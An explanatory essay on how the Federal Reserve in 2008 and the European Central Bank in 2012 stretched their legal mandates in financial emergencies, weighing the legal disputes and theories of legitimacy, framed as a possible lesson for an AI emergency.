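# Central banks' emergency actions at the limits of their mandates, and what they suggest for an AI emergency

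## What central banks are authorized to do, and three ways power can be legitimate

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money, runs the accounts through which commercial banks pay one another, and sets the short-term interest rate that most other borrowing costs follow. Governments appoint its leaders, and voters have no direct say in the choice. A law or treaty gives the bank its objectives and powers, which make up its mandate.

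In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, made emergency loans to contain the collapse of financial firms that were not ordinary banks. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB), the central bank for countries that use the euro, pledged to buy the bonds of governments that investors had begun to abandon. Critics said both had exceeded their mandates. Both banks maintained that they had acted lawfully, and their many defenders now point mostly to the results. The two episodes therefore test whether unelected officials can gain legitimacy from success. The same question would arise in an AI emergency, in which an AI system or its development threatens to cause grave harm before ordinary lawmaking can respond.

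### A narrow goal for unelected officials

The main task of a modern central bank is to keep prices stable. When inflation runs too high, the bank raises its interest rate. Borrowing then costs more, households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to put up prices. Higher rates reduce inflation by lowering output and raising unemployment. In 1980 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised rates as high as 20 per cent, which ended a period of high inflation and drove the world economy into a deep recession.

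Independence means that elected politicians may not steer these decisions. In the European Union, a treaty bars governments from trying to influence the ECB and bars the ECB from seeking instructions from them.

The standard argument for this arrangement is that a government facing an election is tempted to push the economy beyond what it can sustain, because doing so creates more jobs for a while. Prices then rise. If governments do this repeatedly, workers and firms come to expect inflation and build it into wages and prices, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Few people believe the same politicians when they promise to stop, because the temptation will return. A promise to keep inflation low becomes believable when officials who never stand for election set the interest rate.

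*The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* (de Boer and van 't Klooster, 2020) explains how defenders of central bank independence reconciled it with democracy. They argued that a legislature may bind itself. It chooses the goal, price stability, and officials pursue it with one instrument, the interest rate. According to the economic theory of the time, only one interest rate was consistent with the economy's long-run potential, so officials had a technical problem to solve and few political choices to make. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this reasoning in 1993, when it allowed Germany to transfer monetary policy to the future ECB. The court called the bank's independence a "modification" of citizens' democratic rights, acceptable for the sake of a stable currency.

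The evidence for the argument is weaker than its influence suggests. Early studies found lower inflation in countries with independent central banks, but de Boer and van 't Klooster point to another explanation at least as plausible: countries that already dislike inflation, such as Germany and Switzerland, are also more willing to accept an independent bank. Officials also always had more discretion than the theory implied. The European treaties do not define price stability, and the ECB chose the 2 per cent figure itself. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was following its own judgement rather than a formula when it raised its rate to 9.25 per cent in the summer of 1992 because it feared inflation after reunification. The decision broke Europe's exchange-rate system and sent much of the EU economy into recession.

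Voters mostly left such choices alone. In *Monetary Union, Fiscal Crisis and the Preemption of Democracy*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2011) suggests this is because monetary policy can have massive effects on who gains and who loses, but people do not see them at once and cannot easily trace them to a particular decision. Elected politicians can also normally use ordinary legislation to reverse an independent agency's choices or end its independence, as Scharpf (2003) observes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*. The ECB is much more insulated, because its mandate is set by a treaty that the member states can amend only unanimously.

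### Panics and the lender of last resort

Central banks also lend in a panic when private lenders will not, a job older than inflation targets. Douglas Diamond's *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007) describes a bank small enough to work through by hand, using the model from his 1983 paper with Philip Dybvig, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*.

A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank puts the $100 into loans that will be worth $200 next year but fetch only $100 if it has to liquidate them now. It promises $1.28 to any depositor who withdraws now and about $1.81 to any who waits. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money now, though nobody knows in advance which ones. If only those 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates $32 of loans, the remaining $68 doubles to $136, and each of the other 75 gets the promised $1.81. The more people withdraw now, the less remains for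 the rest:

| Depositors who withdraw now | Loans the bank must liquidate | Left next year for each who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 79 | all $100, and still $1.12 short | nothing |

A depositor gets more by waiting as long as the last column stays above $1.28, and it drops below that once more than 56 people withdraw. A depositor who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, even if she doesn't need the money and knows the loans are sound. This means a run will happen if enough people expect one.

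Diamond's bank is illiquid. Its assets are worth more than it owes, but it cannot turn them into cash quickly without a heavy loss. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, even if it has time to wait. Extending Diamond's example shows why this matters to a lender. If all hundred depositors demand their $1.28 today, the bank needs $128. A central bank could lend that sum, take the bank's loans as security and wait a year, when they will be worth $200. It would get its money back with interest. Now suppose that many of the borrowers are in trouble and the loans will be worth only $120. The same $128 still pays every depositor in full, but the central bank makes a loss, and on the day of the run this bank can look exactly like the first.

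Central banks take on this work because they can create the money they lend, in the form of reserves, as explained in *Re-thinking the lender of last resort* (2014) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Central banks also have a reason to act before a run spreads. Depositors cannot see whether their own bank is sound, so a run on one bank makes them doubt others. The founders of the Federal Reserve had this danger in mind. According to Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics*, the Fed's original mandate was to supply an "elastic currency" during financial disruption.

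The classic instructions for a lender of last resort come from the English journalist Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), and are usually summarised as lending freely, on good collateral, at a high rate. The Bank of England had to lend freely because news that it had turned away someone with good security would spread through the market in half an hour and worsen the panic. Bagehot thought it could refuse borrowers with bad security because they were too few for their failure to matter. The high rate acts as a fine on people who borrow only as a precaution, and it protects the reserve. If the rule works as he described it, last-resort lending is nearly as impersonal as setting an interest rate, because anyone with good security gets the money.

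Many later writers doubt that the rule can work so cleanly. Goodhart (1999), in *Myths about the lender of last resort*, calls it a myth that one can generally tell illiquidity from insolvency. He adds in *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard* that a bank that cannot borrow is almost always one whose solvency other lenders already doubt, rightly or wrongly. Goodhart and Lastra, in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*, argue that strict penalty rates can make the lending unworkable, and that central banks should apply them only after the support has been in place for a time.

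In *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes that central banks should never lend to firms that they know, or should know, to be "fundamentally bust or broken". A central bank that does so distributes resources, according to a summary in Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, and most democracies reserve that kind of decision for elected politicians. The principle is sound, but it helps least when officials cannot tell whether a firm fits that description.

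Bagehot's own period is an early warning that emergency lending can weaken legal limits. An Act of 1844 limited the Bank of England's issue of notes, but the government suspended the limit in the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, and by the time of *Lombard Street* everyone counted on it to do so again. The political setting was very different, however. OMFIF's *Lender of last resort regimes must improve in wake of Credit Suisse* (2024), a commentary from a think tank on central banking, notes that the Bank of England was then privately owned and that Britain did not yet have full suffrage. Bagehot's rule for stopping a panic was never meant to explain why, in a democracy, these particular people should hold the power to do so.

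### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Abraham Lincoln's formula of government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Government by the people has input legitimacy, which means citizens have a duty to obey because binding decisions express their own preferences, chiefly through elections. Government for the people has output legitimacy, where the duty exists because the decisions serve the common interest and deal with problems that individuals and markets cannot solve alone.

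Output legitimacy in this sense requires more than a good result. Scharpf also includes safeguards that stop officials from abusing their powers, such as courts, individual rights and accountability to voters. In his 2003 paper, he attributes output legitimacy to institutions whose policies will generally be effective, including independent central banks. One success is therefore not enough, since it might have been luck. He adds that strength in one dimension cannot fully make up for weakness in another.

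A third kind of legitimacy depends on how well officials make decisions between the election and the result. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), calls this throughput legitimacy and judges it by the process's efficacy, accountability, transparency and openness to the people affected. Theorists often argue that the other two kinds can offset each other, so that good results make up for little participation, or the reverse. Schmidt finds that throughput legitimacy works differently. Careful procedure rarely persuades anyone to accept a bad policy, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent process discredits even a policy that works.

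In normal times, a central bank can draw on all three kinds of legitimacy. Its input legitimacy comes indirectly, from the elected legislature or governments that wrote its mandate. Its output legitimacy comes from stable prices, and its throughput legitimacy comes from published decisions, hearings and court review.

Claims about legitimacy can be about what is justified or about what people believe. *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (Scharpf 2007) distinguishes the two. Normative legitimacy concerns whether there are good reasons to obey a decision that goes against one's interests, even when disobeying would be easy. Empirical legitimacy, which others call sociological, concerns what people actually believe and whether they comply because of it. People can accept a power that is unjustified or resent one that is justified. Their beliefs are also hard to measure, because what they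 tell pollsters often predicts their behaviour poorly. Central banks' emergency loans make this harder because they don't require citizens to obey anything. The usual signs of lost legitimacy, such as evasion or protest, may never appear even if the public bears the risk, so their absence is weak evidence of consent.

### What a mandate leaves open in a crisis

The case for delegation rests on a clear goal, a familiar instrument, and a number anyone can use to check the outcome. In a panic, the goal may still be clear, because officials know they should stop the run. But the goal of price stability does not settle which firms or governments to save, on what terms, or at whose risk. In the example of the small bank, the right decision depends on whether the loans will be worth $200 or $120, and officials must decide before anyone knows. If they guess wrong, taxpayers bear the loss, because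 it reduces the profits that a central bank normally hands to the state.

The need for justification grows as the mandate becomes less helpful. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, argues that it rises with the sacrifices a decision imposes and the issue's political importance. Rescuing one firm while letting another fail therefore requires much more justification than changing the interest rate by a quarter-point. This is why critics, as Tucker reports in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking* (2014), charged that central banks had crossed the line into fiscal policy, meaning taxing and spending. Tucker treats the charge as a serious challenge to their legitimacy.

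De Boer and van 't Klooster call the underlying problem an authorization gap, meaning a consequential choice that an unelected body must make with almost no guidance from its mandate. Their leading example is a panic in the market for government bonds. The drafters of the ECB's mandate assumed that spending limits and a ban on bailouts would prevent such a panic, so they did not provide for one. When it came, the ECB could make a good case for intervening, but it could also have justified doing nothing by reading its task more narrowly. Either way, its governing council was deciding how high a country's borrowing costs could go, and so perhaps whether that country went bankrupt.

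The drafters left the ECB's choice of instruments open on purpose. They allowed it to trade almost any marketable asset and, with a two-thirds majority of its council, to adopt other methods as it saw fit. In 1990 they explained that the bank would need to respond to changing markets. The German law on the Bundesbank, by contrast, listed permitted assets and maturities in minute detail. One can therefore argue that the ECB's mandate had no gap, only a broad grant of power. This is true of its instruments, but permission to buy bonds did not establish when the bank should use them to rescue a government, and that was the choice with far-reaching consequences.

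A gap also differs from a prohibition, and in both main cases people disagree about which one the officials faced. When the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, made the euro pledge in July 2012, he said the bank would act "within our mandate". The Bundesbank and, at first, Germany's constitutional court disagreed, as Schmidt (2022) recounts in *European Emergency Politics and the Question of Legitimacy*. The Federal Reserve likewise relied on an existing statute for its loans, but its critics read that statute more strictly. Calling these actions ultra vires, meaning beyond the legal powers of the body that acted, would assume the answer. "Stretch" is the better word where legality is contested, because it means that the officials read an existing power unusually widely and leaves open whether they read it correctly.

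## How the Federal Reserve stretched its emergency lending law in 2008

In 2008, the Federal Reserve stretched a power that came from a single clause Congress wrote during the Great Depression. The clause had become unexpectedly important because ordinary banks now made up slightly less than half of the US financial system. Investment banks, insurers and money market funds made up much of the rest. Many of these firms bought long-term assets with money they borrowed overnight, so their lenders could start a run by declining to renew the loans.

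The government had few ways to stop such a run. Timothy Geithner then headed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks that make the Fed's loans. Geithner explains in *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* (2019) that until October 2008 no US agency could put capital into a failing investment bank or insurer, guarantee its debts, or wind it up outside the bankruptcy courts. The Fed could lend to such a firm, but only on the terms of section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act.

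### What the law required

The Fed normally lends to banks and other institutions that take deposits. Section 13(3), which dates from 1932, let it lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in an emergency. In 2008 the clause set these conditions:

- At least five of the seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent" and vote for the loan.
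- The Reserve Bank making the loan had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.
- A third party had to endorse the loan, which means guaranteeing it, or else the loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank.
- The interest rate had to meet the same loose standard as the rate on the Fed's loans to banks, which is that it should accommodate "commerce and business".

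The Fed had little experience with this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) counts 123 loans between 1932 and 1936, worth $1.5 million in all, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. The Fed then lent nothing to nonbanks under the clause until 2008. An emergency loan to an investment bank was therefore new in practice, but Congress had foreseen such loans. With the 1987 stock market crash in mind, it had amended the clause in 1991 so that the Fed could lend to securities firms against a wider range of assets.

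Most of the later argument is about the words "secured to the satisfaction". The clause sets no minimum amount of collateral and leaves the judgement to the Reserve Bank. Scott Alvarez, Thomas Baxter and Robert Hoyt were general counsel to the Fed's Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury, respectively, when they applied the clause in 2008. *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, 2018) argues that the Reserve Bank still had to reasonably expect full repayment, from the borrower or the collateral, because Congress had authorized the Fed to extend credit, and money that a lender does not expect to get back is partly a gift.

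That still left the Fed a lot of discretion, because in a panic an asset has two plausible values: the price it would fetch today and what it might be worth after the crisis. Geithner says the Fed could use the post-crisis value. The loans of Diamond's small bank also had two such values, but in 2008 nobody knew what assets would be worth after the crisis.

Alvarez and colleagues maintain that all the agencies' actions were "well-grounded in law". Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, disagrees in *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need During a Financial Crisis?* (2016). He thinks the rescues served the public, but that the Fed lacked the legal power for some of what it did and should have had more. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Alvarez and colleagues were defending their own legal advice and Posner had worked for the plaintiff in a lawsuit over the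 rescue of the insurer AIG. Both accept that a government, unlike a private company, may do only what the law permits. The Fed's defenders therefore have to show that section 13(3) authorized each deal, not just that no law prohibited it.

### Four votes for Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of Wall Street's five big investment banks, with assets of nearly $400 billion. On Thursday 13 March 2008 it told the New York Fed that many of its overnight lenders would not renew their loans the next day, and that without help it would file for bankruptcy in the morning.

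The New York Fed's lawyers had a few hours to find a way to lend to Bear Stearns. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study from Yale, describes how they arranged for the New York Fed to lend $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase, a bank with ordinary access to Fed loans. JPMorgan then lent the money to Bear against $13.8 billion of Bear's securities. JPMorgan would not put its own credit at risk, so the Fed would take the loss if Bear defaulted.

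Formally, this was a loan to JPMorgan, a bank, so the Fed could have made it under its everyday powers. But the Board decided that Bear was the true borrower, because all the collateral belonged to Bear and JPMorgan would owe nothing if Bear failed. It therefore concluded that the loan had to be made under section 13(3), a stricter standard than the form of the deal required.

The Board then lacked the five votes it normally needed. Two of its seven seats were vacant and one governor was travelling and could not be reached, which left four. Congress had added a provision for such cases after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If fewer than five governors are available, those who are may approve an emergency loan unanimously, provided they find that immediate action is necessary and take certain other steps. All four governors voted in favor. In a short statement that morning, the Federal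 Reserve (2008) announced that the Board had "voted unanimously" but did not give the number of votes.

This was the Fed's most defensible legal move that year. The Board followed the rule Congress wrote, which covers any governor who is unavailable, though Congress may have been thinking of governors killed or cut off by an attack.

The judgement about collateral was shakier. The Fed did not supervise Bear and had never examined its assets. When a New York Fed official asked where Bear's offices were so that a team could inspect the books, the chief of staff replied, "I don't know. Google it." The New York Fed relied on JPMorgan's valuations, which its own supervisors reviewed, and lent about 6.5 per cent less than the securities' market value. From the first day, it charged 3.5 per cent, the rate for healthy banks, although under its own regulations and Bagehot's rule emergency borrowers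 should have paid more.

The loan did not restore confidence in Bear. Its shares fell by nearly 40 per cent in the first half hour of trading, and other lenders still refused to deal with the firm. By Friday evening Geithner and the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, had told Bear's chief executive to find a buyer before markets opened on Monday.

### Maiden Lane, and what counts as a loan

JPMorgan was willing to buy Bear but not to take on all the risk of about $30 billion of Bear's assets. On Sunday 16 March the Board, this time with five governors voting, authorized a loan of up to $30 billion against those assets. According to the Board's minutes (Federal Reserve, 2008), the loan would be nonrecourse, meaning that the lender can claim only the collateral if the borrower doesn't pay.

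In the final deal, the New York Fed set up and controlled Maiden Lane, a special purpose vehicle (a company created to hold particular assets). Maiden Lane bought the assets with $28.82 billion from the Fed and $1.15 billion from JPMorgan. As it sold them, it would repay the Fed first and JPMorgan second, and the Fed would keep anything left over.

Suppose that the assets were worth exactly what the company paid for them, $29.97 billion, and leave out interest and expenses. The outcomes would then be:

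| Change in the assets' value | What they bring in | JPMorgan | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 3% | $29.07 billion | loses $0.90 billion | breaks even |
| Fall of 10% | $26.97 billion | loses all $1.15 billion | loses $1.85 billion |
| Rise of 10% | $32.97 billion | breaks even | gains $3.00 billion |

JPMorgan's money covered the first 3.8 per cent of any fall in value. The Fed was responsible for all losses beyond that and was entitled to all gains.

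If JPMorgan had kept the assets and borrowed $28.82 billion against them in the ordinary way, it would have been fully liable for the debt. It would have gained $3 billion if the assets rose by 10 per cent. If they fell by 10 per cent, it would have lost $3 billion and still had to repay the Fed in full. The Fed would have received the same payment in either case, as long as JPMorgan could pay. In the Maiden Lane deal, the Fed instead took on the assets' gains and losses as an owner would, with a small amount of insurance from JPMorgan, so Posner calls the deal a purchase.

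Whether Maiden Lane was a loan or a purchase matters because the Fed's power to buy assets was much narrower than its power to lend. It could buy Treasury bonds, securities from the government's housing agencies and little else. If Maiden Lane was a purchase, section 13(3) did not authorize it. The Congressional Research Service (2008) noticed the problem before Posner did. Within two weeks of the rescue, it told members of Congress that the credit was "called a loan", although the Fed planned to liquidate the assets itself.

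Alvarez and colleagues defend the structure. A Reserve Bank may use whatever incidental powers it needs to carry on its lending, and they think these include setting up a company to hold the collateral. Controlling the company let the Fed decide when to sell without arguing with JPMorgan over what the assets were worth. It also made the deal easier to inspect, because the Fed published weekly reports on the assets and outside accountants audited the company. They regard the surplus as payment for taking an unusual risk. The Fed also believed it would get its money back. Geithner reports that securities backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage firms, made up two-thirds of the pool, and that the New York Fed expected a small profit if it held the assets through the recession.

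Much of this explains why it was prudent for the Fed to own the assets, but it doesn't show that the Fed didn't own them. The point about compensation is stronger, since lenders to risky borrowers often ask for a share of the gains. But the Fed took the whole surplus, which left nothing for the borrower, a company the Fed itself had created. The condition about other sources of credit also means little when the borrower is a shell with no business of its own. The Board had treated JPMorgan as a mere conduit on Friday, and by the same reasoning it could have treated Maiden Lane as one.

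The Fed's stretched reading of the law allowed a new kind of transaction, but the Fed still had to believe that the assets would cover its loan, so it could not pay whatever price JPMorgan named. That belief depended partly on the rest of the government, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed a large federal rescue of their own within months. The Fed had asked the Treasury for a guarantee, but Treasury lawyers found that the department had no power to give one, so Paulson signed a letter of support instead.

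### AIG and the price of a loan

On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Fed offered American International Group (AIG), a giant insurance and finance company, a two-year credit line of up to $85 billion. Nobody doubts that this was a loan. AIG was the borrower, it owed the money whatever happened to the collateral, and it pledged substantial assets, including its shares in several large, healthy insurance subsidiaries.

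The dispute is over what the Fed charged AIG. Besides interest and fees, it required the company to hand over convertible shares equal to roughly 79 per cent of its common stock. The Fed passed the shares to a trust for the Treasury's benefit. If AIG were later worth $50 billion, for example, about $39.5 billion would belong to the public and $10.5 billion to the existing shareholders.

Some of those shareholders sued and eventually lost. They objected that section 13(3) authorized loans at a rate of interest but contained nothing about taking over the borrower. Their objection relied on a principle that the agencies' lawyers also accept, that a government body needs permission for what it does.

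Alvarez and colleagues give three legal grounds for the Fed's taking equity in AIG. First, they argue that a power to lend includes a power to charge for the risk, and the Fed had charged fees on top of interest before. Second, Section 13(3) let the Board set "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" on emergency loans, and the Board had approved this one on the condition that AIG give up equity. Third, the Federal Reserve Act lets Reserve Banks use the incidental powers of banking, and commercial banks have long accepted a stake in a troubled borrower, called an equity kicker, as part of their payment. Without a stake, they say, the taxpayer would have carried the risk while the shareholders who had tolerated AIG's risky bets took the gains.

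The argument from fairness is persuasive, and a rescue that left all the profit to shareholders would have been hard to justify to the public. The legal analogy is weaker. The banking rules that the three lawyers cite let a lender take warrants or a share of the borrower's profits, but a 79 per cent stake is large enough to control the company, and few commercial lenders could demand that. AIG could not refuse because it had no other lender, which was also the condition that allowed the Fed to lend to it.

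The Fed soon cut AIG's interest rate because rating agencies feared that the company could not service its debt, and a downgrade would have made the crisis worse. It also replaced much of the credit line with two more special purpose vehicles, modelled on the one for Bear. Maiden Lane II took $19.5 billion from the Fed and $1 billion from AIG, and Maiden Lane III took $24.3 billion and $5 billion. AIG's money would absorb the first losses, up to 4.9 per cent of the total funding in Maiden Lane II and 17 per cent in Maiden Lane III. The Fed was much better protected in Maiden Lane III than it had been with Bear, but Posner's objection applies to all three vehicles, because in each a company under the Fed's control bought assets that the Fed could not have bought directly.

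### Lending to whole markets

Rescuing firms one at a time could not keep credit flowing to the rest of the economy, so the Fed also used section 13(3) to lend to any eligible borrower in a particular market. The Congressional Research Service lists six such programmes, or facilities, of which borrowers used five:

| Facility | Whom it supported | Peak amount | Length of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
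| Term Securities Lending Facility | Large dealers in government bonds | $235.5 billion | 28 days |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | The same dealers | $146.6 billion | Overnight |
| Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Money market funds, through banks that bought their assets | $152.1 billion | 120 or 270 days |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Companies that issue short-term debt | $348.2 billion | 90 days |
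| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Investors in securities backed by consumer and business loans | $48.2 billion | 3 or 5 years |

All credit under section 13(3), including the help for individual firms, reached a peak of $710 billion in November 2008.

The clause requires evidence that "such individual, partnership, or corporation" cannot get credit elsewhere. The Fed relied on evidence about the market as a whole rather than collecting it for each of several hundred borrowers. It took falling volumes and rising interest rates as proof that firms in that market could not borrow adequately. Geithner adds that the Fed read the condition as allowing it to act when a market was deteriorating dangerously, before credit had vanished. Waiting for a complete collapse would have made the lending much less useful. The wording more naturally calls for evidence about each borrower, but the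 condition was meant to stop the Fed from competing with private lenders, and evidence about a whole market can serve that purpose.

The Commercial Paper Funding Facility was a harder case. Commercial paper is short-term debt that companies sell to investors to cover costs such as wages and supplies. Much of it is unsecured, so an investor has only the company's promise to pay. The Fed created another special purpose vehicle, lent it money, and had it buy new paper directly from the companies.

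Posner illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose the Fed wants to lend $1 billion to a company that has no collateral. Section 13(3) forbids the loan unless someone else endorses it. So the Fed sets up a shell company and lends it the $1 billion, which the shell lends on to the company without security. The Fed then counts the company's promise to repay the shell as collateral for its own loan. This leaves the Fed in the same position as if it had made the forbidden loan, because if the company fails, the collateral becomes worthless just when the Fed needs it. If using a shell makes this legal, the security requirement no longer limits what the Fed can lend.

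Alvarez and colleagues base their case on the fees companies paid as well as on the shell. Private investors were originally meant to own the vehicle and bear the first losses, but none came forward. The Fed's lawyers then reasoned that an endorsement is a kind of insurance, since the endorser pays if the borrower doesn't. They had every company that used the facility pay a fee, and had those selling unsecured paper pay an extra premium. The fees went into a pool that would cover defaults, and the New York Fed concluded that this pool secured its loan.

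This partly answers the example, because Posner's shell has no such pool, but how well it does so depends on the pool's size. A premium of 1 per cent a year on $1 billion of three-month paper comes to $2.5 million, enough to cover a total loss on $1 in every $400 of paper. The facility accepted only highly rated paper, so the premium may well have matched the losses the Fed expected. But this kind of insurance works when a few members fail and the rest pay for them. In a crisis many firms can fail together, and that danger had driven private investors away. The borrowers were also insuring one another, whereas a traditional endorser is a third party with its own money at stake.

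Geithner acknowledges that the Fed relied on an "increasingly novel and expansive interpretation" of its authority. Many of his colleagues wanted to stop at protecting the banks and leave the rest to Congress and the Treasury. They feared that going further would damage the Fed's credibility and make it easier for politicians to delay. Geithner and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke shared these fears but decided that keeping the financial system supplied with money was more urgent.

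### Why the Fed let Lehman Brothers fail

The Fed stretched the law for Bear in March but let Lehman Brothers fail in September, and its officials later maintained that the same law had left them no choice. Lehman was larger than Bear and seemed to be overvaluing its large property holdings. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 September, Bank of America would consider buying Lehman only if it could leave behind about $60 billion of the riskiest assets. Rival bankers estimated that Lehman had overvalued $58 billion of real estate by close to half. Geithner notes that these bankers had reason to exaggerate because officials might ask them to share the losses, but everyone who looked thought the shortfall was large.

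That left the British bank Barclays. By Sunday, the rival banks had tentatively agreed to finance the assets that Barclays didn't want. The main obstacle was that someone had to guarantee Lehman's trading obligations until Barclays' shareholders could vote on the purchase, which would take 30 to 60 days. JPMorgan had given such a guarantee for Bear. Barclays could not give one without the vote, so it asked whether the Fed would.

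Alvarez and colleagues explain why the Fed could not rescue Lehman under section 13(3). The guarantee had no upper limit, nobody was willing to endorse a loan, and the weekend's estimates raised strong doubts that Lehman had enough good collateral for a loan that would keep it alive. The New York Fed therefore could not be secured to its satisfaction, as the section required. The Fed did lend to Lehman's US brokerage after the bankruptcy, because that subsidiary had sound assets to pledge. On this account, the Fed held Lehman to the same test as other firms.

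Critics doubt that the test was so firm. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018), the economist Laurence Ball concluded that Lehman had enough collateral for the loan it needed, that officials did not seriously examine the question at the time, and that they decided not to rescue Lehman because of political hostility to another bailout. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously notes that some of the Fed's other rescues also raised concerns about inadequate collateral. As Lehman was collapsing, the Federal Reserve Board widened the range of collateral it accepted from securities dealers, which shows that the Fed could change its own requirements.

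In November 2008 the Fed joined the Treasury and the bank deposit insurer in guaranteeing more than $300 billion of Citigroup's assets, and it structured its own part as a nonrecourse loan to fit section 13(3). Alvarez and colleagues call the legal basis for that agreement relatively straightforward. Citigroup's guarantee covered a fixed set of assets, while Lehman's would have been open-ended, and by November Congress had voted money for rescues. Still, since the Fed's lawyers were able to structure a guarantee as a loan in November, they might have attempted something similar for Lehman in September if their superiors had asked.

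Geithner writes that a loan big enough to save Lehman would have been outside any reasonable reading of the law. He also believed that it would not have worked, because the Fed's money would have paid off fleeing creditors while the business went on losing value. That would have been a good reason not to lend even if the law had allowed the loan, and the same concern had already led the Fed to look for a buyer for Bear instead of lending to it for longer.

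The evidence is consistent with the law having influenced the decision not to lend to Lehman without fully determining it. Under the lawyers' reading, the Fed could not make the loan if officials honestly expected a loss, and there were serious grounds for expecting one. But the statute left it to the Reserve Bank to decide whether it was satisfied with the collateral, which meant judging assets of uncertain value. When officials judged Bear Stearns's assets, they had considered what those assets might be worth over a longer period. The legal scholar Alexander Mehra, who argues that the Fed exceeded its authority in some of its other rescues, concedes that it was for the Fed to decide whether Lehman's collateral was sufficient.

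## How the European Central Bank's 2012 pledge worked

In 2008 the Fed stretched a clause that Congress had written for emergencies, but the ECB had no such clause for rescuing governments. When investors lost confidence in Spain and Italy in 2012, it had to base a rescue on its ordinary power to trade bonds, under a treaty whose drafters had tried to rule out such rescues.

### The limits in the treaty

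The main limits are in three articles of the EU treaty, which the EU's law database publishes as EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012):

- Article 127 makes price stability the ECB's primary objective. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this does not endanger price stability.
- Article 123 forbids the ECB and the national central banks to give governments overdrafts or any other credit, or to buy debt directly from them.
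- Article 125 provides that neither the EU nor any member state shall take on another state's debts.

Countries that use the euro share one monetary policy but tax and spend separately. The Bundesbank's *Statement to the Federal Constitutional Court* (2012) explains how the articles were supposed to keep them prudent. A government that borrowed too much would have to pay investors higher interest than its neighbours did, and it would know that no one would rescue it. This discipline failed before the crisis. The Bundesbank concedes that investors charged the weaker states far too little until 2010, perhaps because they never believed the ban on bailouts would hold.

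*The Sovereign Lender of Last Resort Role of the ECB* (Quinn, 2023) finds that Articles 123 and 125 imply a deeper rule that the ECB will not act as lender of last resort to governments. The treaty does not state this rule. Article 123 bans purchases "directly" from governments, on the primary market, but does not mention the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds. The ECB's statute also lists outright purchases of securities among the bank's normal tools. The ECB relied on this wording, while its critics appealed to the purpose behind it.

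### A run on a government

Governments can suffer runs much as banks do. Take a state with debt of 120 per cent of GDP, its annual national income. Suppose that its economy is not growing and that, before paying interest, it can run a budget surplus of at most 5 per cent of GDP. The table shows what happens if it makes that maximum effort every year:

| Interest rate on the debt | Yearly interest, % of GDP | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
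|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6 | 104 |
| 4% | 4.8 | 118 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 133 |
| 7% | 8.4 | 167 |

At an interest rate of 3 per cent the state can pay its interest and slowly reduce its debt, but at 7 per cent the debt grows until the state defaults. The dividing line is about 4.2 per cent.

Either rate can be reasonable, depending on what investors expect of one another. An investor who thinks others will lend at 3 per cent expects the state to pay, so she accepts 3 per cent. If she thinks others will demand 7 per cent, she expects the state to default eventually and demands 7 per cent herself. If a default would cost her half her money, the extra 4 percentage points over a safe 3 per cent make up for about a one-in-thirteen chance of default each year.

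The process is slower than a bank run, because a government refinances only part of its debt at a time. If a sixth falls due each year, a rise in interest rates from 3 to 7 per cent adds 0.8 per cent of GDP to the yearly interest bill in the first year and the same again in the second. In the example, the bill passes 5 per cent of GDP after two years. But if investors refuse to lend at any rate, the state must find 20 per cent of GDP within a year to repay the debt falling due.

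When a country borrows in its own currency, its central bank can create the money to repay the debt, at the risk of inflation. Spain and Italy owed euros, which neither could create on its own. De Grauwe and Ji (2012), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone*, tested whether this made euro countries more prone to panics. They found that much of the rise in borrowing costs in Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain in 2010 and 2011 was unconnected to changes in those countries' debts or capacity to repay.

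### Why a buyer may not need to buy

The euro governments were setting up their own rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), with €500 billion. Italy had close to €2,000 billion of bonds outstanding and Spain about €800 billion, according to Naked Capitalism's *Why the EU Summit Decisions may Destabilise Government Bond Markets* (2012), which concluded that the fund could not stop a run on either country. If investors expect a fund to run out of money, it can even speed up the selling, because each investor wants to sell before that happens.

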